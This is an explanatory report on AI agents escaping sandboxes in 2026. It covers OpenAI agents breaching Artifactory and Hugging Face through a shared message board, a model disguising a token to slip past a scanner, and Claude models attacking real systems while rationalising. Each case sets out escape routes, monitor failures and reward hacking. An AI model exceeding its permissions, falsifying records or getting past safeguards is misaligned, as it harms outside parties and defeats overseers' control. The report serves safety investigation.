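An ordinary program contacts only the addresses that its programmer or user has given it. If an engineer forgets to close a connection that the program never uses, the mistake can remain for years without effect. But an agent looking for a way to finish a task may try anything it can reach. Anthropic says hacking tests make this especially likely, because they reward persistent, creative probing of the agent's surroundings and because testers run them many thousands of times.

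The incidents at Irregular were not the only sign of this. When Anthropic checked recent tests it had run inside its own sandbox tools, it found various misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a break-in outside the sandbox, and Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Still, an engineer who finds such an opening can't assume it is harmless just because no program has used it before.

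Most models in the name-collision scenario stayed inside the simulation despite the open connection. Several of the others seem to have left it because they had trouble with the task. Opus 4.7 struggled to reach its target, the research model's target vanished, and the early Opus 4.6 could not abort. The prompts added to the problem, because a model told that it has no internet access has a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic now wants test prompts to forbid internet access instead of just stating that there is none.

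Computer security had a runaway experiment long before AI agents. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. According to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, and he meant the program to spread widely without drawing attention or using much computing time. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he made it install another copy after one in seven "yes" answers.

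Morris had badly underestimated how often the copies would query the same machine. Copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and research centres slowed down or crashed. The worm is commonly estimated to have infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time, though that figure was little more than a guess. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the worm had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late.

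Morris and the testers of 2026 both relied on an unchecked assumption, and the consequences fell on people who had never agreed to take part. But Morris deliberately put his worm on a live network, so there was no boundary to leave open. The worm also copied itself, which none of the Claude models did. It could break in only by the few methods Morris had written into it, whereas Mythos 5 worked out on its own how to get a package onto a public registry. Administrators noticed the worm within hours because their machines stopped working. The Claude models left their victims' systems running, and months later the two organisations Anthropic reached still did not know anything had happened.

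## Deliberate escape: when the system breaks through the boundary

The Claude models in Irregular's tests got out through a connection that people had left open. Other agents in 2026 escaped deliberately by getting past working barriers. A developer cannot prevent deliberate escapes just by checking that every setting is correct.

The seriousness of a deliberate escape depends largely on why it happened. An agent may get out because somebody told it to, because getting out helps with a task, or because it has an aim that nobody gave it. It could exploit the same software flaw in all three cases, so investigators cannot determine the reason from the method of escape alone.

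### Three grades of deliberate escape

An escape that the agent was told to attempt is the easiest kind to recognise, because the instruction is in the prompt. It shows what the agent can do but is only weak evidence of what it would do unasked.

An agent may escape its sandbox without being told to, because something it needs for its assigned task, such as a file, is missing and it looks for a solution outside. If this explains an escape, agents that can finish their tasks inside the sandbox should mostly stay there. Those that leave should pursue things connected with the task and drop leads that don't help with it. Investigators can also repeat the run without the obstacle and see whether the agent still tries to get out.

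A system that escaped to pursue a goal of its own would leave different evidence. It might escape when its task gave it no reason to, or carry on after finishing the task. It might work towards the same end across unrelated tasks. Copying its weights to an outside machine would be a strong sign of such a goal if no task called for it. Stealing passwords or gaining administrator rights is weak evidence, because both are useful for almost any goal. Secrecy is also weak evidence, because an agent that hides what it did may only be protecting its score.

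In the deliberate escapes that developers disclosed in 2026, the AI systems either were instructed to escape or did so to complete a task. The largest escape, at OpenAI, is the hardest to classify because some agents sacrificed their own tasks to help others.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested whether an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it was already using internally, could escape a sandbox when told to. It describes the test in the model's system card, the safety report it published with the model in April 2026. A simulated user gave the model a secured sandbox computer that could contact only a few predetermined services, and told it to try to escape and get a message to the researcher running the test. The model got past the network restriction in several steps and gained broad access to the internet. The researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email.

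Up to this point the model had followed instructions. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its exploit on several public websites that were hard to find but open to anyone. Anthropic found this more concerning than the escape. It describes the posting as an effort to demonstrate success, which would make it an overzealous extension of the task. But the message to the researcher reached only one person, while the posts made a way out of a sandbox available to anyone who found them, including other agents.

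Anthropic says the model did not fully escape containment, because it did not demonstrate that it could reach its own weights or any of the company's internal systems.

Earlier versions of Mythos Preview also got past restrictions during ordinary work, without being told to escape. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Some attempts came after the surrounding software had warned them not to work around an obstacle. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal.

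Before releasing the model to its own staff, Anthropic checked for such goals in a 24-hour round of tests and found no evidence of any. It admits the check was coarse. Its automated tests also did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well, and most of the trouble occurred in those sessions. By Anthropic's measures, Mythos Preview took unwanted actions less often than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, but the consequences tended to be worse because it was more capable. A developer can therefore improve a model's behaviour and still increase the risk of escape.

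### A model that did not give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an escape that nobody requested. OpenAI had designed an internal model to work alone for very long periods. It set the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a better method. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but under the contest's rules, entrants post their results on GitHub.

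The sandbox blocked access to outside sites. Earlier models had met the same block and given up on posting. This model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, then published its entry. It had conflicting instructions and followed the contest's over OpenAI's, so it escaped to complete its task, though OpenAI had ruled out the part that required posting.

The harm was slight, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company quickly closed the entry, other contestants had already seen the method. Six successive record-breaking entries cite it, including one submitted by Claude Opus 4.7.

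On another problem, the same model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login token. The model disguised the token to get it past the scanner, and told the user so. OpenAI points out that each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome of the whole sequence.

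OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring and then let a limited group of staff use it again. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since. It published this account on 20 July, the day it found evidence that its agents had broken into another company.

### A message board in the package store

That company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the incident to training runs in early May. The sandboxes in those runs generally had no direct internet connection. To let agents install software, OpenAI gave them access to its own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. That copy could download from the internet.

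On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It could not reach them, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to get internet access through Artifactory, a package store, and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a file of protein data that it couldn't open. It reasoned that some other agent might have a copy and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own.

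The agents had not yet exploited any flaw. OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory login, and Artifactory was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. The intended isolation between runs failed because OpenAI had not enforced it at this point in the system.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to make it contact outside websites for them, relying partly on information from the board. The sandbox's network rules still blocked direct connections, but the agents got round them through a service that the rules allowed. Under Lampson's rule of transitivity, Artifactory should have been confined too.

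Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. OpenAI now concedes that it should have responded faster to early signals like these.

### The alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July

Artifactory's internal access control was the next barrier to fail. On 26 June, agents with an ordinary login exploited another unknown flaw to gain administrator rights, and one created a permanent account for itself. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

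On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The scan was of OpenAI's own network, and the responders had already found the message board. The alert alone might have been easy to misread, because staff who oversee a hacking test expect to see scanning. Even so, the run continued, and for another week agents ran their own commands inside Artifactory and shared the results. Their traffic finally overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July.

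The outage prompted an investigation, which the alert had not done. On 5 July, responders found the unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover, and took Artifactory offline. They withdrew the shared login and blocked the route to administrator rights. By 6 July they had replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy, which also wiped the message board. The leaders of the response did not understand what the board meant, although two groups of colleagues had already seen it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

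The repair seemed to work at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But Artifactory still had its own connection to the internet. OpenAI also could not erase what the model had learned. The company says the agents that built the next message board had trained during the weeks when the first board and the route to the internet were available.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

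Just after midnight Universal Time on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt Artifactory. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas, in a part of the store where others could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main board up to 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

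About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that the public version has.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent got out by exploiting further weaknesses in Artifactory. The same day, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. The application ran a related hacking test and required no login. The agents did not compromise Modal's own platform, but they now had an outside machine from which to launch attacks.

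The agents got their first Hugging Face credentials without breaking into anything. On 10 July, one of them found 14 user credentials that somebody had left exposed in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them on the board.

Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. The company's servers process uploaded datasets so that visitors can browse them, and this one caused a server to return confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. This broke the barrier between a customer's upload and the machine that handles it. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on a worker, one of the programs that process datasets, and eventually on 41 workers.

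From there the agents broke through the isolation between a Hugging Face worker and its host machine, then used stolen credentials to reach other groups of servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups. They also used stolen credentials to join the company's private network, which let them bypass the network restrictions around its code. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets.

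Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. Most of them failed (Fortune, 2026), but enough succeeded for the attack to work. The agents were cautious about destructive commands to cloud services, which they sent only as simulations. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses.

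Early on 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including its main coordinators on Hugging Face, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but do not know why. The attack had already faded by the time Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, so its defenders faced the group at full strength for no more than about a day.

### How OpenAI found out

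Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards rejected the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. Instead, it ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

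Meanwhile, agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own systems. Beginning on 9 July, they replaced a trusted software package in Artifactory with their own to try to get a target machine in their test to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. On 13 July, they obtained the secret key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator credentials, which let them forge new ones.

The most serious compromise came on 19 July. Agents used a single flaw in the Linux kernel, publicly known but not yet patched by OpenAI, to escape a container and take control of the machine running it. They then moved to connected machines.

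A separate run that day used agents based on a different internal model. These agents had not taken part in the earlier attack, but they found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. They used these to regain administrator access, then took control of a cluster of machines that supported OpenAI's sandboxes. They also obtained tokens for services that manage OpenAI's passwords and cloud accounts, and opened public connections that may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic.

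An alert about unusual use of Artifactory's identities finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. The attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, had triggered the alert. On 20 July, nearly eight weeks after agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and found OpenAI's Artifactory address in its own investigation, so it might have traced the break-in to OpenAI anyway.

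OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It later added that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. In August, the company said the incident had not affected customer data. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, so the August statement does not show that all of OpenAI's agents kept user data safe.

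### What kept the agents looking for a way out

OpenAI calls the agents' behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

This closely fits the explanation that agents escaped to complete their assigned tasks, because those that could finish inside the sandbox had little reason to look for help. The number of impossible tasks may be even higher. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that the specified flaw can't be exploited in 30 to 40% of the targets. If so, models may also have found some of the earlier "correct" answers by an unintended route.

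Persistence made the problem worse. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working for a long time and gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. The figures don't fully separate persistence from task difficulty, though, because an agent that solves an easy task stops early.

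Training had also rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by testing a hidden copy. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the copy, submitted the copy as its own work and received a high score. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted privileges, took control of the machine and changed the time.

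The training process could not distinguish this from honest success, so it made similar behaviour more likely. Probing outside the intended limits increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the attack. It adds that users want some shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what training should punish.

The message board had a similar origin. OpenAI trains some agents to divide work using an approved communication tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to exchange information, and the more serious exchanges became more common as training went on. OpenAI thinks the agents had generalised from tasks where cooperation helped.

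The missing safeguards also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. This preliminary result from one test suggests that the research model's tendency to attack depended heavily on the instructions and software it ran with.

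Cheating on hacking tests is not rare, even if this incident resulted from what OpenAI calls a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that AISI found in July that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations, in 8 to 14% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a system other than the intended target in about half of its cheating runs.

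### Answers or the scorer

When OpenAI first disclosed the incident, it said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion from its own evidence. Wijk and colleagues instead found that the models attacked mainly to understand the scorer, the program that marks each attempt.

Their argument rests on the agents having little use for stolen answers. Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not rely on this method, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. They then spent days looking for ways to make a false solution look genuine, and hoped that Hugging Face held records of other runs that would show how the scoring worked.

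OpenAI has since moved some way towards this account. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company still names the search for solutions as a main cause, but it accepts that most agents already had the flag and that many kept attacking because of the check they expected. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had on the first night, and the attack gained them nothing.

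Wijk and colleagues have the stronger case on motive, because they traced the sequence of messages and the agents' plans in detail. But their evidence also has a weakness, because there was far too much material for three people to read and they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors and may have presented the agents too charitably.

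On either account, the agents were trying to pass their assigned test, but the difference matters more to people who design tests. If agents were only looking for answers, developers could remove the incentive by keeping the answers off the internet. But an agent trying to find out how its work will be graded may attack anything that could hold a clue.

### Agents that gave up their own tasks

The agents were meant to work alone, but one with a large budget took charge of much of the effort on the board to deceive the scorer. It gave out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. It also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but produce useful information for the rest.

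OpenAI says some agents stopped considering what would help them finish their tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. An agent that sacrifices its task in this way is no longer escaping in order to complete it. This is the closest any published case comes to a system escaping for a goal of its own.

There are good reasons to stop short of that description. The agents' shared aim, which they had picked up from their assignments and each other, was to pass ExploitGym. Many of the agents that volunteered for risky experiments believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. The coordinator also lost interest in Hugging Face when its servers turned out to have no connection with the test. Agents with a wider ambition would have had a strong reason to keep such valuable access. When agents tampered with their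 own records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found no case where the stated purpose was to fool people.

Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but some refused on ethical grounds, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also interfered with each other and ignored requests to pause.

A harder objection is that these agents were no longer doing their assigned task in any ordinary sense. They were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Many had concluded that the task was impossible but kept trying to get a high score. OpenAI never asked for this, though its training had rewarded it. The line between a means to a task and a system's own goal therefore depends partly on whether a high score counts as part of the task. It does here, because each score belonged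 to a test that OpenAI had set, and no agent is known to have pursued anything unconnected with such a test.

### An ordinary search task

The Hugging Face attack grew out of a test that told agents to hack, but a later escape at OpenAI did not. On 20 September, a research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The model found nothing with the search tool OpenAI had provided, then tried several public search engines directly. The sandbox blocked these attempts, and the model began testing whether it could reach the internet at all.

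OpenAI had not fully filtered the service that looks up internet addresses, and the agent used it to send questions about its task to an outside chatbot. This was a deliberate escape even though part of the boundary was open, because the agent had already run into working blocks and was looking for a way around them to complete its task.

OpenAI's monitoring had improved a lot since the summer. It raised the highest level of alert about 12 minutes after the first reply from outside, and a person was investigating three minutes later. The system should then have stopped the training run automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether the run had ended. Someone shut it down by hand two and a half hours later. A separate monitor for suspicious address lookups had missed the activity because it did not cover that training environment.

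OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in less than three months. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the protections OpenAI had added after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient.

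## How investigators judge what the system knew and intended

Investigators rely mainly on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, to judge whether an agent knew it had left its sandbox, or would have stopped if it had known. This text is useful evidence, but it comes from the system under investigation, which can leave out what influenced it or write a poor argument for something it was going to do anyway.

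Anthropic changed its view of its own incidents for this reason. In the summer of 2026, it published two explanations, six weeks apart, of the same events.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic described the incidents in Irregular's tests as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test and connects the model to its tools. Anthropic thought the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably", because it had told them they had no internet access. Mythos 5 had reasoned that the environment must be staged because the date was 2026 and it did not recognise the authorities vouching for the websites' security certificates. Anthropic also noted that only the newest of the three models, the internal research model, had stopped when it recognised that a target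 was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) withdrew much of the company's earlier account. Anthropic now identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on its task even when this could cause harm. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

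Anthropic concluded that the models' mistake was less reasonable than it had first thought, but it still found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task or had tried to evade oversight. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. Several of their experiments avoid part of that problem by testing whether a model acts differently when the evidence changes.

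### Reading the reasoning

Anthropic began with what the models wrote during the incidents. Mythos 5 described 72% of the results of its actions as part of the simulation and didn't address the question in another 27%. It clearly called a result a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. One of these was PyPI's bot protection, but the model abandoned that conclusion in its next action. It noted five times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, but never while considering a harmful action, so these remarks are weak evidence that it didn't care which it was. It never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

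The internal research model tested whether its environment was real and wrote tens of thousands of words about those tests. It found genuine security certificates, but also replies that seemed to arrive too fast to be real. It judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to a real environment and 38% to a simulated one, with the rest ambiguous or undecided, and wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated. Opus 4.7 did not debate the question and wrote openly that the website and its users were real.

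Anthropic says it trusts reading a model's reasoning and asking follow-up questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the results. But that experience did not prevent the mistake in July, which came from taking the reasoning at face value. The reasoning text is a good record of the justifications a model produced, but a much poorer guide to whether they affected its actions.

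### Asking follow-up questions

Anthropic also cut each transcript off at chosen points, inserted a question from a human as if somebody had interrupted the run, and collected the model's answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 this share had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package some 1,150 actions later. Over the same period, the model collected more evidence that the internet was real.

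The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not see. When researchers asked why it was continuing after it had conceded a small chance of real harm, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its plans in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then, when challenged, called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% at most. The two answers cannot both be honest reports of the same belief, although Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

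Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When the researchers asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that the permission did not. The internal research model also admitted fault more readily than Mythos 5. It always accepted at least partly that its reasoning had been biased, and in 28% of its answers it reversed its position and said the environment was real.

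The wording of a question affected the answers. A pointed question can also prompt a thought the model never had during the run. Opus 4.7's concession shows that it could work out that it lacked permission once asked, but not that it had done so before attacking.

### Replaying a run with the evidence changed

If a model attacks because it believes its target is simulated, stronger evidence that the target is real should make it attack less. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue from the edited point many times.

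Investigators replayed Mythos 5 from just before the model committed to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Its behaviour hardly changed, and it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays. This is the best evidence against the July explanation, which attributed the attack to the model's belief that the target was not real, because that belief could weaken without making an attack less likely.

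When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. So whether the target was real did affect what the model did, but it resolved any doubt in favor of going ahead.

When the model was reminded immediately before its next action that only the systems named in the task were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 40% of the time when three of its own turns separated the reminder from the next action. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two models.

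Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence because it was mainly mistaken about what it was permitted to do. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model already accepted that the company was real. It acted against the company's site in 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with the record. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. A firmer note from the operator stopped the behavior completely.

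Replays of the internal research model undermined the hopeful part of the July report, in which the model had recognised a real company and stopped. Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real. Anthropic does not know whether the model has a small, independent chance of stopping at each step, in which case it would probably stop eventually, or makes the same choice each time, in which case it might never stop.

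These replays are artificial because they begin in the middle of a run that may already be full of harmful actions, so the model may be continuing a pattern it would not have started. Another AI model graded most of the results, and it may be too strict or too lenient. Such a bias would usually affect both edited versions in a comparison, so Anthropic trusts the differences between versions more than any single percentage.

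### Showing the evidence to a fresh copy

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real, while the model had clearly labelled 1% as real during the run. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%.

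So both models could recognise the evidence, but the gap for Mythos 5 exaggerates its bias. The copies had to answer a direct question about every result, whereas the original often didn't address that question. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access, which would make a sensible person harder to convince too. The comparison is fairer for the internal research model because Anthropic drew the evidence from the stretch in which the model was debating the question. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

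### Examining internal activations

In the last method, researchers try to interpret a model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes text. This method does not depend on anything the model says. One of Anthropic's tools translates activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. Another measures how similar they are to the activations that usually come before a given word.

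Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced text indicating that the environment was real. The second tool found slightly more activity associated with words such as "perhaps" when the model described the environment as simulated. Anthropic also looked at 210 answers in which the internal research model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with its task. The first tool gave consistent signs of rationalisation in only 10 of them. Opus 4.7 had openly called its target real, so investigators had less to look for.

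These results support a suspicion, but Anthropic regards them as inconclusive on their own. The translation tool's output can include fabrications. When the tool describes a model as building a justification for continuing, it may only be summarising the text the model is writing.

The company was also assessing its own products. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check its analysis, and METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks.

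### Rebuilding the test in a simulation

The four incidents at Irregular involved only seven runs, too few to estimate how often a model would behave this way. Anthropic therefore built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outside system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

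These figures make Mythos 5 look unusually bad, but they don't show steady improvement from one model to the next. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, lower than both newer models.

The absolute rates are probably too high, because the AI system that ran the simulation was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use is given an impossible task with unclear permissions. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake, so it might not behave the same way towards a real company.

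Järviniemi and colleagues, who investigated the AISI incident, advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. This advice is sound because the models at Irregular wrote the same thing while attacking real systems. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

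Anthropic also tested models on ordinary programming jobs that they could not finish without probing or breaking the sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this, although its own chart shows an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 70%. The behaviour is therefore not limited to Mythos 5 or to hacking tests.

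Anthropic could not find a single cause, but one training decision probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The company worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found the other version more usable, so it released the version trained without them. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a small later experiment, a version trained with more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better).

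### Agents that wrote down that they were out of scope

Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were much more open about what they were doing. The METR and Redwood Research investigators found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was not part of the task. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another accepted that exploiting outside systems was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided the attack was an intended part of the exercise.

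The agents could also choose to hold back. One had found email credentials on the hacked Modal machine and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the message board first, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. Such restraint was rare. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, and none that alerted anyone.

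These admissions are more credible than Mythos 5's denials, because a bias towards finishing the task would tend to produce excuses rather than admissions of breaking the rules. The agents also worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but a search found no attempts to manipulate their own reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read that reasoning.

The number of agents that recognised the limit is less certain. About 700 agents took part in the attack, but the finding comes from an early check of only 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn from a set that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. The investigators later obtained a much fuller set but used it mainly for other questions. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, which carries the risks of error and bias already described.

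OpenAI also set the terms of the six-day investigation. It chose the dates, and the agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. The investigators say that, apart from the gaps they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

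More seriously, the investigators could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. This ruled out the kind of replay that revealed the most about Mythos 5. The agents' reasoning shows that some of them recognised a limit, but nobody outside OpenAI can test what would have made them respect it.

### The argument over "rogue"

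Headlines in July said OpenAI's agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, the Surrey computer scientist, rejected the word. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In his view, the agent had cheated, and letting it get that far was "probably slightly reckless". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant that the model behaved far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than that it had malicious goals of its own. He said hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

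Neither Woodward nor Hobbhahn thought the agent had turned malicious, so they agree on more than the headlines suggest. Woodward's objection to the word "rogue" is useful because the word can make a badly contained test sound like a rebellion and draw attention away from the people who ran it. But he was speaking the day after OpenAI's first disclosure. Later reports revealed that the instructions limited agents to one specified flaw and that some agents knew they were going beyond it, which makes it hard to maintain that they simply did what they were asked. Hobbhahn's narrower meaning of "rogue" fits the evidence better, though a reader who sees only the word is unlikely to know which meaning the writer intends.

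### Which decisions depend on the answer

Whether and how to retrain a model depends heavily on what went wrong in its reasoning. If Mythos 5 had made an honest and reasonable mistake, Anthropic could have corrected the prompt without retraining the model. A model that explains away evidence needs different training, including practice at giving up on impossible tasks.

Predicting what would stop a model from attacking also depends on judging what it knew and intended. The replays suggest that a clear notice forbidding access would usually stop Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 would need an unmistakable statement that its target was real, or a reminder of its limits at the right moment. A developer that misjudges why a model attacked may add a warning that the model ignores.

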